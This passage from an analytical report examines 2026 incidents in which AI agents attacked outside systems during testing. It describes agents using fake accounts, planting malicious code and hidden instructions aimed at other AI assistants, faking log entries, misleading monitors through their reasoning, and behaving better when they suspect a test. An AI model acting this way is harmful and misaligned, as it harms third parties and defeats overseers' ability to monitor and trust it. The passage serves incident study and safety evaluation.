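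The two original versions differed in ways other than the exercises, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Still, the decision is a good example of what Reason called a latent condition, because people made it months before anyone saw the harm. Since it was a human choice about the model, the usual division between a faulty machine and faulty management doesn't fit it well.

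Anthropic also learned that one of its monitoring systems, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, shared the weakness of its July analysis. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. If Anthropic had kept to its first account, it would have had little reason to run that check and might have gone on trusting the monitor.

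### Two reports and their headlines

In July, many headlines presented the incidents as a case of rogue AI, although Anthropic's report blamed a misconfiguration. Examples include *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) and *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) stated that Anthropic had described its technology as having "broken out", but in Anthropic's report those words refer to OpenAI's models.

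Other outlets were more careful. PBS used a headline about models hacking organisations "during testing", and a second Fortune story (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the incidents were more of an operational failure. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to explain that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

The July headlines were wrong about how the models reached the internet, and the September assessment did not change that. But the headlines' emphasis on the models' conduct turned out to be more justified than it had seemed, for reasons their writers couldn't have known.

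News coverage then gave Anthropic's change of mind less prominence than the discovery of a fourth incident. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story, mentioned the biased reasoning and recklessness only well down the page. It also repeated the "operational failure" label without explaining that the company had revised it. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* also led with the fourth case, and Infosecurity Magazine described that case in detail but left out the new diagnosis. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, however, mentioned Mythos 5's reckless behaviour directly under its headline.

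A new incident is easier to report than a change in how the incidents are understood, because the replays take several paragraphs to explain. In Anthropic's preliminary view, the fourth incident was no more serious than the other three, so the headlines gave most attention to the part of the assessment that added least to that understanding. These few outlets can't show how much coverage each report received overall. At least one outlet did put the alignment problem in its headline. A week earlier, after the company's August statement, TechSpot published *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*.

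Some readers of the full assessment still favoured the misconfiguration account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quoted both definitions of misalignment but called the incidents a problem in "the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". There is good reason for this view, since all four incidents happened in environments built by the same vendor. But the shared vendor doesn't explain why Mythos 5 ignored evidence that it was on the real internet, or why it did much worse than Anthropic's other models in the same simulated task.

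The misconfiguration explanation also appears in the OECD's incident monitor. The AI-generated summary in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) attributes the break-ins to "misconfigured test environments". The entry is dated 1 September, one day after Anthropic publicly added two alignment issues to that explanation.

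## The UK AI Security Institute's incident: internet access by design, July to October 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its test agents to the internet, and the network was working as intended when one agent tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software. Anthropic's models, by contrast, had got online because of a misunderstanding, so one could argue that a correctly configured network would have prevented the trouble.

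AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated corporate network for agents to attack) with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and because a human attacker would have it. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

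### The attack on an open-source project

In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target is expected to install. It proposed a change containing malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run its code.

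The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

### A decision that had gone out of date

Giving a model internet access on purpose can still be a mistake. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It was already using finer network controls in its other evaluations. It also said it had not thought that models with alignment training needed instructions to avoid outsiders.

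AISI had some warning before its agents' attacks, which took place between 25 and 28 July. On 21 July, according to the AISI blog, the Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on the same day. These warnings probably seemed less serious at the time than they do in hindsight, since cheating on a test is quite different from deceiving a stranger, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while AISI's already had internet access. Still, this was an organisational failure, and a search for misconfigured networks would have missed it.

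AISI did make one clear configuration mistake. In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. Like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, this probably pushed agents towards targets outside that scope. It can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

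### Ten runs in 122

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The number of runs is a better basis for a rate than the number of actions, since most of the actions came from one line of activity by a single agent. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure.

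| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The intervals show roughly which underlying rates are compatible with the counts. They are calculated here by the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The pooled figure of 8.2% does not describe any single model and depends on how AISI divided its runs among them. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, one would expect about 26 bad runs. If AISI had left Mythos 5 out, there would have been one bad run in 79.

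Even these intervals are too narrow, because the method assumes that runs are independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so some of the nine runs may have been influenced by an earlier one.

Still, AISI's nine in 43 is a better estimate of propensity than Anthropic's six in 141,006, because every AISI run combined a hard task with open internet access. The estimate applies to Mythos 5 on a very hard hacking task with the model's filters off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt. AISI was right to warn that it could not say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

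### Telling the model that its target was real

In August AISI did not know whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was attacking a real person. The agent had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely and reasonably believed they were, the obvious remedy would be to tell agents more clearly what is real.

AISI's researchers tested this with replay experiments, published on 23 October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When an agent on a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction. The researchers generated such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 statements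 indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the responses of the outside world, so nobody was at risk.

The added statements made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place it continued in every one of 25 replays. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

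They also asked the model questions from the same starting points instead of letting it continue. After about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even though the statements had not changed its actions.

Then the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays, down from all 25. Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three attacks, and it is alarming that a model would continue at all under that heading, but the 22 replays without an attack matter just as much for choosing a remedy. Anthropic's replays in September had shown a similar pattern, in which evidence that a target was real had little effect and an explicit prohibition had a large one. A clear list of what is off limits would probably have prevented most of the harm attempted at AISI,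 though a 12% attack rate would still leave maintainers at risk.

Because the attack rate was 100%, the replays can't show a small effect, and 25 attacks in 25 replays is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%. Another limitation is that the model was resuming an attack already under way. This is a greater limitation for the other models the researchers tested, which inherited an attack that Mythos 5 had begun. GPT-5.5 often continued that attack, but it never completed such an attack when it started from scratch in separate simulations.

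Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

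Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to answering questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. A simpler possibility is that the question makes a model consider something it would otherwise skip. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, a model's good answers in an interview are weak evidence of how it will act when carrying out a task.

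When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for answering no. It argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme. And it reasoned that the maintainer couldn't be a real person because a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

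The researchers listed 15 such arguments, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. The researchers took this as evidence of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. They also judged the arguments knowing that the maintainer was real, which could have made arguments for the wrong conclusion easier to fault. However, most of the 15 are logically flawed whether or not the maintainer was real.

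### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI had meanwhile built a broader test with 100 invented hacking challenges, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. It first used the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before the model's release. In September, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The filters, which would probably have blocked much of this, were off.

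The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had led to the most attacks in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The sentence was easy to add, but about one run in twelve still resulted in a complete attack.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. There was no operator, so the harness replied each time with a stock message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. An agent in the Hugging Face intrusion had likewise accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation. AISI's own evaluations use the stock message as standard, so the fault in the harness and the fault in the model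 are closely connected here. An automatic reply stating that nobody has granted permission would fix the harness and show how much of the model's fault remains.

### When a model suspects a test

In October AISI published results from the same scenarios for eight models.

| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
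| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected an attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same habits might score much higher. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably also too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit a text-length limit before they were due to end.

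Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, look far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well otherwise, and the real maintainer in July was not part of an alignment test.

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing and never attacks where it suspects an alignment test. If it suspects a test in 98% of runs, its measured rate will be 1.2%, close to that of Opus 5, even though it behaves no better when it suspects nothing. If it suspects a test in only 80% of runs, a measured rate of 1% would imply a rate of 5% in the others, a twelvefold improvement on Mythos 5. Suspicion could account for the whole fall only if the model suspected a test in nearly every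 run, so some real improvement seems likely. But a model can also suspect a test without writing so, which makes the size of the improvement very hard to estimate. The stated reasons in the table don't settle it either, since a model that suspects an alignment test has good reason to write about scope and harm.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presented this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' results. AISI's published position is the more modest one that it can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

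A different suspicion can raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack, expecting no real harm. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. This was correct, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Some of its evidence was wrong, however. It once called a 64-character string fake because it counted only 63 characters. Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated, so AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour merely because the model wrote that nothing was real.

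### Caution and "hacking spree"

In August, AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". It stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox and that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The Record reported both the request and the admission. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) stayed close to AISI's wording. Other headlines were more dramatic, including Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) and TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*.

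"Spree" suggests that both companies' models constantly took such actions, but one company's models accounted for 17 of the 19, and 112 of the 122 runs contained none. AISI had also supplied material for a dramatic story by describing the incident, in the same post, as the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Between August and October, Anthropic shifted its emphasis from the testers to the model's conduct. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In its October assessment, it called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). As with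 Anthropic's own incidents, closer study of the transcripts prompted the shift.

The October findings therefore gave some support to the headlines that had put the model first. They also led to a new one, Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), whose full version adds that the AI continued "even when tests flagged the risk to real people". These warnings were given in later replays with a simulated maintainer, but a reader could easily think that somebody warned Mythos 5 during the July attack and it continued anyway. When the researchers not only warned the model but told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

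## Incident reports that separate the agent's part from the infrastructure's

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped giving a single cause for their incidents. OpenAI had concluded that the intrusion into Hugging Face was a failure of alignment as much as of security, and Anthropic wrote that it did not regard its own cases as "operational issues alone". These are better diagnoses than "rogue AI" or "misconfiguration", but an engineer with a limited budget also needs to know how much of the harm each repair would have prevented and whether it would work elsewhere.

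Cybersecurity investigators, like accident investigators, tend to find what they look for. Ebert et al. (2023), in *Learning from safety science*, point out that companies often explain an incident by one isolated event, such as an employee's bad click. A standard form can help, because investigators who must fill in a separate entry for each kind of cause can't simply stop at the first one they find. (They can still write "none".)

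### The records each kind of cause needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's incident into three groups and list the records that would show whether each was present.

System factors stay the same whatever job the agent is doing. They include the training data, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding. Even the developer can have trouble identifying them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users, and the company's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. To find such a cause, investigators need the system's documentation and a log of every change to the system.

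Contextual factors are features of a particular use of the agent, such as its task, its tools and the information it receives. Examples are an impossible task and a login with more access than the job requires. The relevant records are the user's instructions, the pages and files the agent read, and details of each tool, including its permissions and error messages.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. In the invented parcel-firm case, the agent might overlook the firm's name on the login page (an error of observation), or notice the name but wrongly take the firm for part of the exercise (an error of understanding). It might recognise a stranger's server and break in anyway (an error of decision), or intend only to read the files but delete them with a badly written command (an error of action). The deleted records look the same in all four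 cases, but a clearer label on the permitted machines would be much more likely to prevent the misunderstanding than the deliberate break-in. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe observable behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind. The main evidence is the agent's actions and written reasoning.

Outsiders seldom have that evidence. In 2025 security researchers found a weakness called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public documents that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious instructions and the outgoing data. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized that they were not and followed them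 anyway. Without the logs, nobody outside Microsoft could judge whether its repair fixed the cause.

Logs also contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted extracts into the incident report, along with the exact version of the model and a description of its tools. The developer would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. Ezell and colleagues accept that companies can't store everything indefinitely, and note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation. But somebody has to notice an incident before the logs are deleted. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August. If a 30-day limit had applied to its test records, they would have been deleted by early March.

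### Drawing the causes as a tree

Engineers use fault trees to show how factors combine, which a list doesn't do. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends them for AI systems. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works down, asking at each level what would have to happen first. Branches joined by AND must all occur, while any one of those joined by OR is enough.

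For the parcel firm, the top of the tree is the loss of its records. That requires an agent to get into the firm's server and do damage, AND nobody to stop it in time. The agent can get there in one of three ways:

- somebody left a connection open by mistake, AND the agent used it to attack an outsider; OR
- somebody provided a connection on purpose, AND the agent used it to attack an outsider; OR
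- the agent broke out of a sealed environment AND attacked an outsider.

Unlike the multiplication of three chances used earlier for the same case, the tree gives a break-out its own branch beside the forgotten connection.

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the harm. This tree has three, one for each way out. A forgotten connection appears in only one of them, while an attack by the agent and a failure to stop it appear in all three. Reliable monitoring, or an agent that reliably leaves outsiders alone, would therefore block every route, but perfect network configuration would not.

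The analyst can assign a probability to each event, then multiply the probabilities at each AND and, if they are small, roughly add them at each OR. But multiplying works only if the events are independent, and an impossible task can make an agent more likely both to look for a way out and to attack what it finds there. An analyst who used ordinary runs to estimate the two probabilities separately would then underestimate the chance of both happening.

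In a 2024 project for a course on AI alignment, Simon Mylius proposed using language models to infer trees of possible causes from incident reports. This would let researchers compare causes across far more incidents than people could analyse by hand. But the model has only the report to work from. If a news story attributes an incident to a rogue agent and never mentions the network, the tree will either have no branch for the network or have one that is only a guess. These trees are useful as lists of hypotheses to check against the logs.

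Fault trees also work best when some part has failed. At AISI, the network worked as its designers intended, and staff had switched off the filters deliberately. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses a different method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson, one of the Therac-25 investigators, helped to develop. An analyst using it maps who or what is supposed to control each part of a system, then looks for situations in which that control would be missing, late or wrong. An analyst applying it to AISI's tests would soon ask who could have seen an agent writing to a stranger and stopped it, and would find that nobody was watching the runs in real time.

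### Describing before explaining

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares existing definitions, classifications, monitoring practices and report forms, and finds inconsistencies throughout. Only some definitions of an incident include near misses. The European Commission's draft form has a field for an incident's end date, which could mean the day the harm stopped or the day somebody repaired the system. There is also no agreement on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident, and OpenAI's roughly 700 attacking agents also count as one, so a total of "AI incidents" that includes both has little meaning.

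More basically, people disagree about what the reports are for. A regulator deciding which cases to investigate needs only a few lines, while someone trying to establish the cause needs the logs.

Sidhu and colleagues drafted a form that would have helped with several of the summer's disputes. The reporter first describes what the system did, under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations." The reporter then gives suspected causes in a later section by ticking any number of boxes, including the model, the deployment, the organisation and "unknown". The reporter also marks dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, and can submit follow-up reports.

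On such a form, Anthropic's July statement that its models had believed the outside systems were simulated would have gone under suspected causes, and the description would have contained only what the models did and wrote. But the draft doesn't apply the labels "known" and "estimated" to individual causes, where they would be especially useful. It also has no separate entry for what people had told the model or which warnings they had missed, and its checkboxes don't show how much each cause mattered. The accompanying guidelines on monitoring cover systems after release, but all three of the summer's cases happened during tests.

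### The summer's cases on one form

Seven questions cover most of what investigators needed to establish in the summer of 2026. The Anthropic column describes the three incidents the company disclosed in July.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the path out come from? | Agents made it by exploiting flaws in a shared package server | People left it open by mistake | AISI provided it on purpose |
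| What had people told the model? | To use only the specified weakness | That it was in a simulation with no internet access | Nothing about leaving outsiders alone; some prompts made the task look unsolvable |
| What evidence could it see? | The task's rules, Hugging Face's live systems and encouragement from other agents | A real company's website, a working public software registry and other signs of a live internet | A public software project and people who replied |
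| What did it do? | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | Models broke into three organisations' systems | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| What stopped it? | Unknown for many agents; Hugging Face shut out the rest | One model stopped by itself; Anthropic found the incidents later, in old records | The maintainer refused the code, and staff ended the runs after an alert |
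| Which safeguards were off? | Hacking filters, product instructions and monitors of written reasoning | Hacking filters | Hacking filters; AISI had no real-time monitor for the runs |
| Which warnings did people miss? | A sighting of the message board in May and an alert on 27 June | Models' written remarks that their targets were real | An earlier attempt by a model to get into AISI's own systems |

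Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, drew the distinction in the first row in August. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he objected that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic's models had been online by accident, and AISI had connected its agents deliberately. He grouped Meta with Anthropic. Meta had just disclosed that a testing error gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Martin said the common factor was that "they weren't being monitored".

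The fault tree supports Martin's emphasis, since a failure to stop the agent appears in every cut set, but "not monitored" doesn't quite describe what happened. A security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the staff who investigated let the run continue. AISI's general security monitoring caught its agents after several days. Anthropic had a monitor, but Mythos 5's written reasoning misled it, a problem that noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* emphasised. Reports therefore need to record whether anyone was watching, whether they recognised what they saw, and whether they then stopped the run. Installing a monitor in response to Martin's criticism addresses only the first of these.

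The "unknown" entry for what stopped OpenAI's agents comes from METR. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. METR's investigators think an outside process ended the runs but couldn't establish what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Anyone who knew only about the shut-out would probably credit the defenders with ending an attack that had mostly ended for another reason, and might then expect the same defence to work against agents that keep running.

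Of the cases in the table, the missed warning at AISI is the closest to United's near miss before the crash of Flight 514. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, describes a test that somebody had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It failed, but set off a security alert. The incident already involved an impossible task, a persistent model and open internet access. But AISI had been the target, and the fix it described was to improve the security of its own systems, which did nothing to protect a volunteer on GitHub.

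### Changing one thing at a time

A completed form still doesn't show which entries affected the outcome. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a handbook on accident investigation, describes the usual approach, which is to ask whether the incident would have happened without a given factor. Investigators can often test this with an AI agent by running it again without that factor, whereas after a plane crash they mostly have to rely on argument.

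One experiment keeps the environment the same and changes the model. It can test a claim that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made about AISI's incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." If that were the whole explanation, other models in the same tests should have attacked outsiders about as often as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while five other models took none in 44 runs between them. If all six had been equally prone to do so, all nine bad runs would have fallen to Mythos 5 by chance only about once in 900 times. (That calculation treats the runs as independent, which they weren't entirely.)

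This doesn't affect Mitchell's other point, that the word "rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Perhaps the other five models were just less able to attack anyone. AISI's study of cheating is some evidence against that as a general explanation, because more capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI concluded that training methods make a substantial difference. Yet every model in that study cheated some of the time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several companies suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. He could be right even if models differ greatly in how often they behave this way.

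The other experiment keeps the model the same and changes its surroundings. OpenAI did this and found that the rate of attacks on outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions from its products. AISI added one sentence about scope to GPT-6 Astra's instructions. Such comparisons show how much people could achieve without retraining the model.

Testing an improved model or an improved environment alone is not enough, because the effect of each may depend on the other. To detect this, investigators need to test all four combinations of original and improved model and environment.

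### What each repair would have prevented

Suppose Model A takes a severely harmful action in 80% of runs when a path to outside systems is open, and Model B does so in 30%. These are roughly the rates Anthropic measured for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in its simulated task. Suppose also that neither model can do any harm when the path is closed.

| Harmful runs out of 100 | Path open | Path closed (assumed) |
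|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 |
| Model B | 30 | 0 |

A company running Model A with the path open should expect 80 harmful runs in every 100. Closing the path would prevent all 80, or 100% of the harm. Replacing Model A with Model B would prevent 50 of them, or 62.5%. The two figures add up to 162.5% because both count the 50 harmful runs that, on average, either repair would prevent, while only closing the path would prevent the other 30.

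It would therefore be wrong to assign 62.5% of the fault for the incident to the model and 37.5% to the network, or to argue that the model played no part because a closed path would have prevented the incident.

Averaging over the order of the two repairs forces the shares to add up to 100%. If the company closes the path first, that prevents 80 harmful runs, and changing the model then prevents no more. If it changes the model first, that prevents 50, and closing the path prevents the other 30. The averages are 55 runs for the path and 25 for the model, or about 69% and 31%. Economists use this method, called the Shapley value, to divide the profits of a joint venture. It might be a fair way for a laboratory and its contractor to split a bill for damages, but it is less useful to an engineer, because no repair the company could actually make would prevent 55 harmful runs.

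The zeros in the table are the weakest assumption. Suppose instead that the models can sometimes break out, so that with the path closed Model A still does harm in 10 runs out of 100 and Model B in 2. Closing the path now prevents 70 of the original 80 harmful runs, or 87.5%, and changing the model as well prevents another 8. The better model therefore removes four-fifths of the remaining harm, whereas with the first set of numbers it added nothing once the network was sealed. Which set is closer to the truth depends on how good the agents are at breaking out, and OpenAI's agents were able to do so in July.

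The answer also depends on the setting. If a customer needs an agent that can use the internet, sealing the developer's test network doesn't protect them, but a better model might prevent up to 62.5% of the harm there too if the rates carry over. AISI wanted its agents to have the internet access of a human attacker, so it could have restricted that access but not removed it.

For each repair, investigators should state what share of the harm it would probably have prevented where the incident happened, and in which other environments it would help. In the example, they would report that closing the path prevents all of the harm in this test but doesn't help in settings that need internet access, and that changing the model prevents about five-eighths of the harm here, with its effect elsewhere estimated from one simulated task. Readers who prefer a rogue-AI account or a misconfiguration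 account could still argue about blame, but they would have the same two figures to work from.

### How far the evidence goes

Real incidents seldom produce numbers as tidy as 80 and 30. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, compared with nine in 43 for Mythos 5. At face value, these rates imply that replacing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol would have prevented 86% of Mythos 5's bad runs. But a standard 95% interval for that figure runs from about zero to 98%, because the estimate depends so heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's single bad run. The counts are enough to show that Mythos 5 stood out from the group, but not how much any particular replacement would have helped.

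Anthropic's July incidents present a different problem. Nobody knows in how many runs the models were both stuck and online, so the rate of bad runs in that situation can't be calculated. The total of 141,006 was only the scope of a review, as BTW Media warned its readers. It also left out the transcripts that Anthropic discovered in August. To use two hypothetical figures, six bad runs would be 1% of 600 stuck and online runs, but half of 12.

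Researchers can avoid both problems by rebuilding the situation as a simulation and running it hundreds of times, but the model may behave differently if it suspects the situation is simulated. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory, and separately examined whether those models could tell a test from real use. Reporting both results helps readers judge how far to trust a low rate of misbehaviour.

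Investigators also have to be careful with an agent's own account of why it acted. In AISI's study of cheating, models often wrote nothing about the prohibited action in their reasoning, and when researchers asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the specific action, because it controls how much it writes at each step. Missing reasoning doesn't show that the model failed to notice the rule, and a written excuse doesn't establish why it acted. An incident description can include what the model wrote, but claims about what it "believed" or "wanted" belong with the suspected causes.

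The records may be false. Some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in the transcripts that METR read, but OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had seen affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if METR read a different copy of the record, which is a good reason for investigators to specify the copy they used. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any later change is detectable. That would help against agents that try to edit their history, as some of these agents wanted to do. It wouldn't help against the trick that worked, in which an agent ran one command while appearing to run another, because that entry was false when the system recorded it.

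METR's investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. An AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying but couldn't rule it out.

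The best check on these incident reports is records that the agents can't access, and the victim often has some. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials, which helped them establish that they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server.

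## Who reports, who investigates and what is left out

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026, its engineers knew what the attacker had done but not who it was. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and instructions, as well as the staff who had handled the earlier alerts. A victim usually sees only what happens on its own machines. To learn more, outsiders depend on what the developer must legally report, what it chooses to publish and whom it gives access.

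### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports and lists what they should contain.

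California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state (Mayer Brown, 2025). *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists what they must tell the state.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
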